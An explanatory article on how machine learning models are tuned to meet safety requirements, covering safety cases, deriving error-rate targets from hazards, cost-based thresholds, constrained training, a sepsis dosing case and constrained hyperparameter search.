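# Tuning machine learning models to meet safety requirements and documenting how the values were chosen

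## Which values in a machine learning model are tuned, and why does safety depend on them?

A machine learning model is a program that people build by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Fitting sets most of the numbers inside the model, but developers still have to choose how large a model to use, how long to train it, how heavily to penalise each kind of error, and how high a score must be before the output triggers an alarm or a brake. Engineers tune these values by trying alternatives, comparing the results and keeping what works best. Where a wrong output can injure someone, tuning is also a safety decision, and whoever approves the system has reason to ask why the developers chose these values.

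*CT Scans As Video* (Parvahan, Hoseyni and colleagues, 2026) trained a small image model to draw boxes round haemorrhages, or bleeding, inside the skull on CT scans, so that a hospital could move urgent cases to the front of the queue. The model attaches a confidence score to each box, and a threshold decides which boxes count as findings. In an invented example, a set of scans contains 100 haemorrhages, and at a high threshold the detector reports 80 findings, of which 78 are real. Its recall, the share of haemorrhages that it finds, is 0.78, and its precision, the share of findings that are real, is 0.975. With a lower threshold, the same model might report 120 findings, 90 of them real, which raises recall to 0.90 and lowers precision to 0.75. Misses drop from 22 to 10, while false findings rise from 2 to 30.

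Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. Parvahan and colleagues treat recall as the most critical measure for triage, since a missed haemorrhage can kill, but they also want few false alarms, which tire radiologists. The same trade-off arose in US schools that used AI-based weapons scanners from a company called Evolv. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a complaint that an Evolv scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and that an attacker then stabbed a student with it. School officials later raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, double the earlier rate by the FTC's account, as reported by Gizmodo.

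### Weights and hyperparameters

Training determines the values of the model's weights, also called its parameters. The haemorrhage detector has about 2.6 million of them. Most of the safety guidance addresses supervised learning, in which developers collect pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, such as a scan and the boxes that a specialist would draw on it. They assume that some unknown function f maps inputs to labels, and they look for a function h that approximates it. A loss function measures how far h's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss.

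A hyperparameter is a value that this procedure does not learn, so a person or a search program must supply it. Parvahan and colleagues trained their detector for 50 passes through the data, on 16 images at a time, with a particular optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights). These choices are hyperparameters, and so is the threshold. A setting, usually written λ, is one complete choice of hyperparameter values. The number of possible settings grows quickly as hyperparameters are added. To follow a haemorrhage from one slice of a scan to the next, the same team added a tracking program with three more hyperparameters, and a search over 17 values of one, 11 of another and 4 of the third covers 748 settings.

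In some safety guidance, "model parameters" means the values that developers tune, or both those values and the weights, so a claim that the parameters are appropriate needs careful reading.

### Four levels of choice

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) sorts hyperparameters by the part of the system they govern. Model-level hyperparameters define the architecture, such as the type of network and its depth and width. These choices affect safety. Parvahan and colleagues compared the smallest models from four generations of one family of detectors, and the best found about three more haemorrhages in every hundred than the worst.

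The learning level covers the values that steer training. These include the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights), the batch size, the strength of any penalty on complexity, and the rule for when to stop. A model that trains for too long can overfit, which means it fits the noise in its examples and then does badly on new cases. In a car, this could mean missing pedestrians on streets unlike those in the training footage. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a University of York method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe, describes one remedy, in which developers end training once the loss has stayed within a small margin for ten iterations.

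At the inference level, hyperparameters such as the haemorrhage threshold determine how an output becomes an action or a decision. Another kind of threshold determines when a model must hand a case to a person or a fallback system instead of acting alone. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts patients with retinal disease into four grades of urgency. Lowering its threshold for "urgent" reduces missed emergencies but increases needless referrals. For large language models, Farzaneh and Simeone list the safety filters and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each next word. Both influence how often the model refuses a request.

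The deployment level covers how the finished model runs, including the numerical precision with which the hardware stores weights and intermediate results. Lower precision saves memory and time, which are both limited in a vehicle. But rounding shifts the scores slightly, so a pedestrian who scored just above the braking threshold on the developers' machine could score just below it on the road.

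Some levels are harder to change than others. A new architecture or learning rate requires a new training run, and for the largest models even one run is a major investment. Developers can change thresholds and precision on an existing model, which makes it tempting to adjust them late. Farzaneh and Simeone confine their own methods to such values.

A threshold needs to be tuned again for each new version of a model, because a value that is safe for one training run may be too high for another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) gives, for each of a range of detectors, the highest threshold that still meets the requirement to detect pedestrians in the foreground. That limit varied greatly between training runs of detectors with the same feature extraction, as did the number of ghost detections (pedestrians reported where there were none) at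 that threshold.

### The tuning loop and the division of the data

Developers tune settings at the model and learning levels in a loop. They fix a setting λ, and training finds weights w(λ) that make the loss small on the training data. They then measure the resulting model on validation data, which are labelled examples not used to fit those weights. Based on the result, they change λ and train again. To tune a threshold, they can keep the same weights and repeat only the measurement. "Validation" here means a frequent check by the development team, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*).

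Each turn of the loop can produce a candidate model, and two runs under the same setting can produce different candidates because training is partly random. Several may meet the safety requirements. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through this case for a stop sign detector. They suggest plotting each acceptable candidate by its missed signs and its false detections, and choosing one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate does better on one kind of error without doing worse on the other. Several candidates can be Pareto optimal, so somebody still has to judge how much a missed sign matters compared with a needless stop.

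Once developers have chosen a setting because it did well on certain examples, its score on those examples is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on others. Parvahan and colleagues tested the haemorrhage detector on 66 patients kept out of training, and split the data by patient so that slices of one person's scan could not appear in both sets. On those patients, the detector without the tracking program had a recall of 0.643 and a precision of 0.703, compared with 0.979 and 0.970 on the training scans. A hospital that relied on the training figures would have expected the detector to miss about 2 haemorrhages in every 100, but on new patients it missed about 36.

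Hawkins and colleagues therefore call for three sets of data. The developers use development data, which include the training and validation data, to create models and compare settings. They check the candidate models on internal test data, which must not have been used to create them. Verification data stay hidden from the developers until they have a model they consider fit for release.

The verification data are hidden from developers, even though the internal test data already provide a check, because a model can easily be fitted to a single example. If developers know that the last candidate failed on an image of a cyclist at dusk, they can add the image to the training data or search for a model that happens to get it right. The new candidate will then pass on that image but may still fail on other images taken at dusk. The people who gather verification data also have a different aim,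 which is to break the model. They look for realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and include more of them than ordinary driving would supply.

### Safety requirements and safety cases

These checks need a standard for what counts as good enough, which an ML safety requirement provides. It is a measurable condition on the model that engineers derive from a hazard of the whole system. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues begin with a vehicle that fails to stop at a junction. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, how many signs the vehicle will meet, and how much distance it needs to brake. From this they derive a requirement that the detector correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the vehicle's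 path. Since a car that brakes for no reason risks a rear-end collision, they also limit false detections to less than 1% in each frame. These limits apply to the component and still have to be translated into measures that developers can apply to the model itself. General accuracy is unsuitable because it counts every error equally, whereas Hawkins and colleagues observe that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

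In the definition Paterson and colleagues use, a safety case combines evidence with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. A safety case for a detector on British roads therefore does not automatically hold on German roads. Regulators and standards bodies have long required safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. For a machine learning component, the argument draws on test results and on an account of how the developers made the model, including the values they tuned.

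### How tuning became a question for safety assurance

Assurance here means producing grounds for justified confidence in a system. Ashmore and colleagues surveyed the assurance of machine learning in 2019 and found "no clear consensus" on how developers should tune hyperparameters. Developers usually accepted the values that a software framework offered, set values by hand from the literature or experience, or used trial and error. Some treated tuning as a learning problem and automated it. York's online guidance for practitioners, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, repeats the finding in *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*.

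The 2019 survey lists two gaps that matter more for safety than the lack of an agreed tuning method. Researchers did not sufficiently understand how hyperparameters affect a model's performance, and they lacked ways to base tuning on the operating context, such as the roads or hospital wards where the system will work. Ashmore and colleagues add that a tuning strategy that is optimal today may not stay optimal as the model and its data change. They also note that companies often keep the hyperparameters of proprietary systems confidential because so much of a model's success depends on them, so an outside assessor may not have access to them.

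In AMLAS, published in February 2021, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to demonstrate that they have tuned the selected model's parameters appropriately for its safety requirements, but leave open how to tune them. Developers should also record in a development log how they determined the parameters. Paterson and colleagues kept the claim in their 2025 version, which states that the model parameters "are appropriate for meeting the defined ML safety requirements". Both versions concentrate on conventional supervised models such as image classifiers, and the later one excludes large language models. Farzaneh and Simeone, writing in 2026, still describe ordinary tuning as a best-effort search for good average performance, with no formal guarantee about the resulting setting.

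An assessor who receives a tuned threshold can ask whether the model meets its safety requirement at that value, whether the developers chose the value by a sound method, and whether anyone outside the team can check the choice. The answers can differ. If a team tries hundreds of thresholds on one small set of scans and keeps the only one that passes, the model may be safe enough, but passing is weak evidence of that because the threshold may have passed by luck. Another team may use a careful method with a small, stated chance of error and still choose a threshold that fails the requirement. If neither team kept a record, the assessor can run new tests and count the misses, but no test of the finished model can show how many other settings the developers tried.

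## How is a safety requirement turned into a target for tuning?

A tuning program needs a number it can calculate from a model's outputs on labelled examples. To derive that number, engineers decide how often they can tolerate a hazard, work out what share of those occurrences the model may cause, and express the result as an error rate.

### From a hazard to an error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies these steps to a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a "No Entry" sign. The hazard is that the aircraft taxis into a prohibited area. A neural network looks for the signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew once it has confirmed one. The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment classes a missing alert as a minor failure. Civil aviation guidance allows minor failures an average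 probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

Safety engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, to divide this allowance among the system's parts. The sign detector's share is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight encounters two such signs, so the limit per sign is half the detector's share, or 2 missed signs in 10,000.

That limit applies to signs, but the network works on images. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses in different images are independent, then

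P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which brings the probability down to about 1 in 20,000. The developers now have something to measure: the false negative rate, or the share of test images containing a sign in which the network fails to report it. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images to estimate the error rate closely enough.

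For the last step, Paterson and colleagues instead combine the three requirements for their stop-sign detector into one measure. Two of the requirements limit missed signs and false detections, and the third is that the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, and it must be at least 0.90. A single number is convenient for tuning, but a detector could reach 0.90 with very few false detections and too many misses. The developers therefore have to show that a detector with an mAP of 0.90 also meets the three original requirements, which includes working out real distances from the video images.

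The derivation can also involve judgement that is hard to retrace. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that a car on a motorway must stay within its safe driving area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour. For the model that detects lane markings, they assume that errors can lead to further errors over as many as 143 consecutive video frames. On that assumption, the error rate must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. Citing protections elsewhere in the car and validation results, they then set the required accuracy at 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. There may be good reasons for the change, but they leave the full derivations to later work, and they still use the stricter 0.027 to derive their minimum recall of 0.910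 and precision of 0.995. An assessor would want to see the calculation that leads from 0.973 to 0.889.

### Why average accuracy is a poor target

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. If only 1 image in 100 contains a "No Entry" sign, a network that never reports a sign is 99% accurate. The false negative rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from images that contain a sign. But it is still an average, so it can meet its limit even if the system fails badly in some conditions.

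Suppose that Pai's aircraft encounters 1 in 10 signs in fog, and that the network misses 55% of the images taken in fog and 5% of the others. The overall miss rate for images is 10%, as required, but the system would fail to confirm about 53% of the signs in fog. Over all weather it would miss about 5 signs in 100, more than 200 times the limit. The calculation that turned the limit for signs into one for images went wrong because it assumed that misses are independent and that every image is equally likely to be missed. Pai defends the assumption of independence, but anyone who reuses the method has to check it for their own camera and weather.

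One remedy is to apply the limit separately to each condition. Paterson and colleagues require the stop-sign detector to keep its mAP of 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and several levels each of ambient light, obstruction and sign damage. These make 1,728 combinations, and few development teams will have enough images to measure an error rate in each. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore advise engineers to define operating conditions only by features that affect the model. Road surface quality matters to a lane detector, for instance, but air temperature may not.

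Limits can also apply to each class of object. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driving model that sorts objects into ten classes, with a minimum accuracy for each. Five candidate models meet all ten minimums, but each does better than the others on a different class, so the best model for a country road may not be the best for a city.

The order of errors matters as well as their rate. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses 14 frames in a row out of 140 therefore causes a crash, although one that misses every tenth frame has the same miss rate and never loses the vehicle. A requirement for this car should limit the number of consecutive misses as well as the average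 number of misses. It should also count only misses in the region that matters for the car's path, as the paper does.

The consequences of failing to detect a hazard depend on how the vehicle should have responded. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models road junctions where a missed hazard can lead to a serious accident if the vehicle should have braked fast, or a minor one if it should have braked slowly. A tuning target that counts these misses equally could favour a model that does well on the less serious cases.

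### Weighted terms, hard limits and filters

Developers can use a measure and a limit in tuning in several ways. They can add the miss rate R(λ), multiplied by a weight w, to whatever else they want to reduce. They can impose a hard limit by minimising the other quantity only among settings with R(λ) ≤ α. Or they can produce a set of candidate models, remove those whose miss rate exceeds α, and compare the rest on their other qualities.

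In the following invented example, the miss rate must not exceed 5%, and the developers also want few false alarms. The last two columns give the false alarm rate plus w times the miss rate, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Sum with w = 1 | Sum with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 12 | 16 |
| B | 6% | 3% | 9 | 21 |
| C | 4% | 6% | 10 | 18 |

With a weight of 1, B has the lowest sum, but it breaks the limit. With a weight of 3, A has the lowest sum, and it is safe but produces more false alarms than necessary. Only a weight between 1.5 and 2 selects C, and nobody could have known that range before seeing the results. A hard limit selects C without any weight. A filter removes B and leaves the developers to compare A and C, perhaps on qualities they never put into a formula, such as speed on the vehicle's hardware.

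A weighted sum picks a winner even when every candidate is unsafe. A filter would leave no candidates, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers in that case to go back to the data or to the requirements themselves. A weighted sum is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit that must hold, and is better suited to harms that people are willing to trade against each other, such as a few more needless referrals for a slightly shorter wait. A search that applies a hard limit while it runs can give the same answer as a filter, but it can avoid using most of its training runs on models that will fail.

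### Thresholds from costs and thresholds from miss rates

For an operating threshold, developers can sometimes calculate the best value instead of searching for it. Suppose a model outputs the probability p that a hazard is present, a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Staying silent has an expected cost of p · C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p · C_FN is greater than (1 − p) · C_FP, and rearranging this gives the threshold

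t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, t = 1/20 = 0.05, so the system should raise an alarm even when the probability of a hazard is only 6%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle behind this rule: for any table of costs, the best output is the one with the lowest expected cost.

The derivation assumes that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the true probabilities of events. For example, a hazard is present in 5% of the cases with a calibrated score of 0.05. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the threshold minimises expected cost for decisions based only on a calibrated score. Many models are not calibrated. If a hazard is present in 10% of the cases that a model scores at 0.03, the system will not raise an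 alarm for them, and the expected cost will be 1.9 per case instead of 0.9 with an alarm.

A model calibrated on its training data can become miscalibrated in use if hazards are more or less common than they were in that data. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a correction. If a model is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then used where positives are four times as common as negatives, its threshold should be 0.2 instead of 0.5 when both kinds of error are equally serious. Safety applications often need the opposite correction, because developers collect extra examples of rare hazards for training. Suppose half the training cases are hazardous but only 1 in 100 is hazardous in use, and a missed hazard is 19 times as serious as a false alarm. The threshold on the uncorrected score should then be about 0.84 instead of 0.05. A team that kept 0.05 would get far more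 false alarms than the 19-to-1 weighting justifies.

Developers can avoid relying on calibration by trying many thresholds on validation data, adding up the cost of the errors at each, and choosing the one with the lowest total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this method, and the widely used software library scikit-learn includes a tool for it. The result depends on having enough examples of the high-cost error, which are often the hardest to collect.

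None of these methods limits the miss rate. If a model cannot tell difficult hazards from harmless cases, many hazards will score below 0.05, and the threshold with the lowest expected cost will miss them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. If the hazard analysis sets a maximum miss rate, developers can use that to set the threshold instead. With 200 hazardous examples and a limit of 5%, they choose the highest threshold that leaves no more than 10 of the examples below it. This requires neither costs nor calibrated scores, but the miss rate on new examples may exceed the limit unless developers also allow for sampling error. The false alarm rate needs a separate limit because this method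 does not control it.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real cases that the model detects against the share of harmless cases that set off a false alarm, with one point for each threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. A maximum miss rate is a horizontal line on this graph, and the developers choose the leftmost point of the curve that is on or above the line.

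Hawkins and colleagues reproduce such a curve for the "urgent" grade of the retinal referral model, which sorts patients into four grades of urgency. A star marks the trade-off that was acceptable for the system. Eight specialists classified the same test cases, and each is plotted as a single point. If a specialist's point lies below the curve or to its right, some threshold lets the model catch more urgent cases with the same number of false alarms, or as many urgent cases with fewer false alarms. The specialists' results therefore provide a standard outside the model for choosing the threshold, although the specialists also differ among themselves.

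The curve only separates "urgent" from everything else, so it counts an urgent patient sent to routine care the same as one sent to the semi-urgent queue. The graph therefore comes with a table showing how many patients of each grade were mistakenly given each of the other grades. The model classed 13 urgent patients as routine, while one of the specialists classed 20 that way. If the hospital's main concern is urgent patients who wait for months, this count measures the hazard more directly than any point on the curve.

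### Training towards a requirement

Developers can also build the requirement into the loss function, so that training moves the model's weights towards it.

The simplest way is a class-weighted loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by a number that depends on its class. If hazardous examples have a weight of 19, training treats each one as if the data contained 19 copies of it. This has much the same effect as the cost-based threshold. With the usual logarithmic loss, an ideal model that would have output p now outputs 19p / (19p + 1 − p), which equals 0.5 when p is 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 on the new score therefore gives the same alarms as a threshold of 0.05 on the old one. A team that applies both the weight and the lower threshold makes the same adjustment twice, and its system raises an alarm whenever p exceeds about 0.003. Weighting helps more than changing the threshold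 when the model is too simple to get every probability right, because training then concentrates on avoiding the more serious errors.

The weight of 19 expresses a cost, and no one can tell in advance what miss rate it will produce. When the requirement is a limit, developers can use a constrained loss,

L(θ) + μ(R(θ) − α),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary loss, R is the risk (here the miss rate), α is the limit, and μ is a number that is never negative, called a Lagrange multiplier. The term in brackets is positive when the model exceeds the limit. Instead of fixing μ, the training program adjusts it as follows:

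1. Hold μ constant and adjust the model's weights for one or more steps to reduce the whole expression.
2. Measure R(θ) and subtract α.
3. Add this difference, multiplied by a step size η, to μ. If the result is below zero, set μ to zero.
4. Repeat until the risk settles at or below the limit and the loss stops improving.

Suppose the limit α is 0.05, the step size η is 10, and the weight μ starts at 1. If the miss rate is 0.12, μ rises by 10 × 0.07 to 1.7, so misses count for more in the next round. If the miss rate then falls to 0.08, μ rises again, to 2.0. At a miss rate of 0.04, the model is within the limit and μ drops to 1.9, so the ordinary loss counts for relatively more. The program is in effect searching for the weight that developers would otherwise have to guess. If the method finds the best solution, the final μ also measures how quickly the ordinary loss would fall as the limit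 is relaxed. With μ at 2, relaxing the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.02.

The method has practical weaknesses. A miss rate changes only when an example crosses the threshold, so it can't be used to determine which way to adjust the weights during training. Developers replace it with a smooth approximation, but a model can keep the approximation within the limit while its actual miss rate exceeds it. With neural networks, μ and the miss rate can also keep oscillating, especially if η is too large. The program usually measures R on training data, so developers still have to check the finished model on other data.

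Robust training addresses a different kind of requirement, that the output should not change when the input changes slightly. For each training example, the program searches within a set distance ε of the original input for the altered input that changes the output most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus a coefficient β times that change. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. Raising β makes the outputs more stable but usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. A team can train models at several values of β and keep those that meet both the accuracy and robustness requirements.

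The distance ε needs as much justification as β. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user who knows a network's output is stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06 still knows little about how it will perform in rain. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use a model of fog instead, and an illustrative graph shows mAP falling below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. Engineers can then compare that level with the fog the vehicle is likely to encounter. Training against the same kind of simulated fog would tie ε to a condition a driver would recognise.

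### A hazard that changed the training objective

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used a loss function to address a hazard. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team adapted a published model that recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. The reward depended mainly on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and less on changes in organ function and blood lactate along the way. A doctor would write down a dose, then see the model's recommendation and make the final decision.

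Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers reviewed the treatment process for ways it could harm a patient. One hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm or a stroke. They listed an unsuitable loss function and poorly tuned hyperparameters among the possible causes. They derived a main requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They also derived several supporting requirements, including that the loss function penalise hazardous behaviour.

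The team first tested the original model on the records of 2,160 patients kept out of training. They counted patients whose dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in any single step. Doctors had made such a change for 60 patients (3%), while the original model recommended one for 756 (35%). The model had learnt from records of what doctors did, but nothing in its reward or loss discouraged sudden changes.

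Jia and colleagues then made two alterations. They added the change from the previous dose to the model's inputs, and they added a penalty to the loss:

λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0),

where V is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ is a tuned weight (not to be confused with λ for a whole setting). The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that. With the modified model, the number of patients with a sudden change fell to 170, or 8%.

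The large fall from 35% to 8% shows that a hazard analysis can find a fault that the usual measures of treatment quality would miss. Because the team made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed. The team judged the main requirement met, even though 8% is almost three times the doctors' rate. "Close to clinician practice" has no number attached, so another assessor could reject the same result. A limit such as "no more than 4% of patients", agreed before training, would have settled whether the requirement was met and given the team a value at which to stop raising λ₂.

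The 0.75 threshold also has a weakness. The model chooses among five dose levels, and the median doses are 0 at the lowest level, 0.04 at the next and 0.786 at the highest. A jump from the lowest level to the highest is a change of 0.786, which is penalized. A jump from the second-lowest to the highest is a change of 0.746, so, going by these medians, it is neither penalized nor counted. Yet the two jumps are almost the same for the patient, and both end at a dose that doctors usually consider high.

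Such a gap matters more once the measure becomes a training target. When developers use the 0.75 line only to assess a model, some dangerous jumps go uncounted. But if they also penalise changes above the line during training, training can reduce the penalty by replacing jumps of 0.786 with jumps of 0.746, which improves the count but does little for patients. The published results don't show whether this happened, but a count of all jumps of two or more levels, before and after the modification, would. More generally, developers can keep a second measure of the hazard out of the tuning and check whether it improves along with the first. Hawkins and colleagues also require a check on the requirements themselves, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them and seeing whether accidents still occur.

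### Who sets the costs and limits

According to Hawkins and colleagues, the machine learning team gets the acceptable level of risk from experts in the field or from regulation. The figure can come from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards, or from people who will use the system or know the setting well. In aviation, published guidance links each class of severity to a maximum probability, so Pai could look up the 1 in 1,000. But that figure applies only because the pilots remain the main protection. Pai leaves the system's automatic braking function out of the analysis. If it were included, the engineers would have to reassess the severity and perhaps tighten every limit that depends on it.

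Many fields have no such table. A doctor or a driver decides what risk is tolerable case by case, and society generally accepts this because a qualified person is accountable for the decision. With a model, someone has to specify the tolerable risk in numbers beforehand. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers and experts in the field to agree on these numbers over several rounds of discussion. Developers are badly placed to set them alone because they may not know how a delayed referral affects a patient, while a hospital manager may not realise that reducing false alarms will increase the number of missed cases.

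A decision threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement openly. A threshold t on a calibrated score minimizes expected harm only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The common default of 0.5 therefore treats both errors as equally bad, and a threshold of 0.002, perhaps chosen to meet a strict limit on the miss rate, implies that one miss is as bad as 499 false alarms. Developers can ask the clinicians or safety engineers responsible for the system whether they agree with that ratio.

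## How are settings searched for under a safety limit?

Developers usually have to try a setting to learn whether it meets a safety limit. For a learning rate or a loss weight, each trial means training another model, so they can try only a small share of the possible settings. How they choose which settings to try affects whether they find one that meets the limit and what they can answer when an assessor asks why a loss weight is 19 and not 12.

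### Defaults and manual trial

Some developers run no trials and accept their software framework's default value. They justify it by saying that it has worked for other people, on other data and usually judged by average performance. That may be good enough for a batch size, but it is a weak reason for choosing a decision threshold, because whoever set the default knew nothing about the hazard.

In manual tuning, a developer looks at the last result and changes a value on a hunch. Someone with experience can reach a good setting in a few attempts. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a monograph on search methods, warns that a developer who studies every result can end up exploiting patterns in the validation data. The steps to the final value are also hard to retrace, so an assessor may have only the developer's recollection to rely on. Ashmore and colleagues consider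 manual tuning typically impractical because models have so many hyperparameters, and they suggest automated search instead.

### Grid search and random search

In grid search, developers list a few values for each hyperparameter, and a program tries every combination. The haemorrhage tracker's 748 settings form such a grid. The choice of the final combination is easy to explain and check because it gave the best result of all those listed. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five values for each of six hyperparameters make 15,625 settings, and a budget of 60 trials allows only about two values for each, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calculates.

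Random search draws each trial's settings from a distribution that the developers define over the search space. Sixty draws give 60 different values of every continuous hyperparameter, which helps when only one or two of the six hyperparameters make much difference and nobody knows which. Earlier results don't affect later draws, so the developers can run all the trials at once.

The independence of the draws also makes it possible to calculate the chance of success. Let q be the probability that a single draw lands in the region of good settings. A draw misses the region with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw lands there is therefore

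1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the good region is the best 5% of the search space, q is 0.05. With 60 draws, the chance of missing it every time is (0.95)⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the chance of at least one hit is about 95%.

"Best 5%" here means the best settings that together have a 5% chance of being drawn. They may not be safe. If only 1% of the space meets the safety limit, 60 draws have a 45% chance of finding a setting that does, and a 95% chance takes 299 draws. The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, but it can affect q. In the monograph's example, each hyperparameter that matters must fall in the correct half of its range. With three such hyperparameters, q is 1/8 and a 95% chance takes 23 draws. With six, q is 1/64 and it takes 191.

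Random draws can also leave large gaps. With two hyperparameters, four draws have only a 3 in 32 chance of reaching all four quarters of the space. (The monograph prints this figure for three hyperparameters and eight draws, but its formula gives about 1 in 400 for that case.) Latin hypercube sampling reduces the problem by dividing each hyperparameter's range into as many intervals as there are draws and placing one draw in each interval.

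### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick the next trial. After a few initial trials, a program fits a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The classic choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of each setting λ as a normal distribution with mean μ(λ) and standard deviation σ(λ). The uncertainty is small near settings the program has tried and grows with distance from them.

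An acquisition function then scores the untried settings, and the program tries the one with the highest score. A common choice is expected improvement. If f(λ) is the unknown result, such as a false alarm rate, and β is the lowest result so far, then

EI(λ) = E[max(β − f(λ), 0)] = σ(λ) · [νΦ(ν) + φ(ν)], with ν = (β − μ(λ)) / σ(λ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

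Suppose the lowest false alarm rate so far is 10%. For one setting, the surrogate predicts 9.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, which gives an expected improvement of about 0.5 points. For another setting, far from any earlier trial, it predicts 11% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The second prediction is worse, but its expected improvement is about 1.1 points because the true rate could be much lower. The program therefore tries the second setting next, refits the surrogate with the new result, and repeats until the budget runs out.

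The monograph compares Bayesian optimisation with random search by tuning two penalty terms of a classifier, repeating each search with 50 random seeds. Bayesian optimisation consistently found better settings. However, it runs one trial at a time, so random search can finish sooner when many computers are available. As before, the final value is chosen because it was the best one tried. The program can also log why each trial looked promising, though that explanation is only as reliable as the surrogate.

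### Adding the limit to the search

For a safety limit, the program fits a second surrogate to the constrained quantity, here the miss rate R(λ). It multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets the limit α:

score(λ) = EI(λ) × P(R(λ) ≤ α).

The program scores each setting by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of meeting the limit. A setting with an expected improvement of 0.03 and a 0.3 probability of meeting the limit scores 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. Another with an expected improvement of 0.015 and a 0.9 probability scores 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135, so the program tries the second setting. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Hierarchical Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) applies the same principle to a plant disease classifier that must meet deployment constraints.

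The rule favours safe settings but can still choose one that is likely to break the limit. If the first setting's expected improvement were 0.05, its score would be 0.015 and the program would try it, despite a 70% chance of breaking the limit. On recorded data, that only wastes a training run. The rule also measures improvement from the best setting so far that meets the limit, so it cannot be used until such a setting has been found. One workaround is to search first for any setting that meets the limit.

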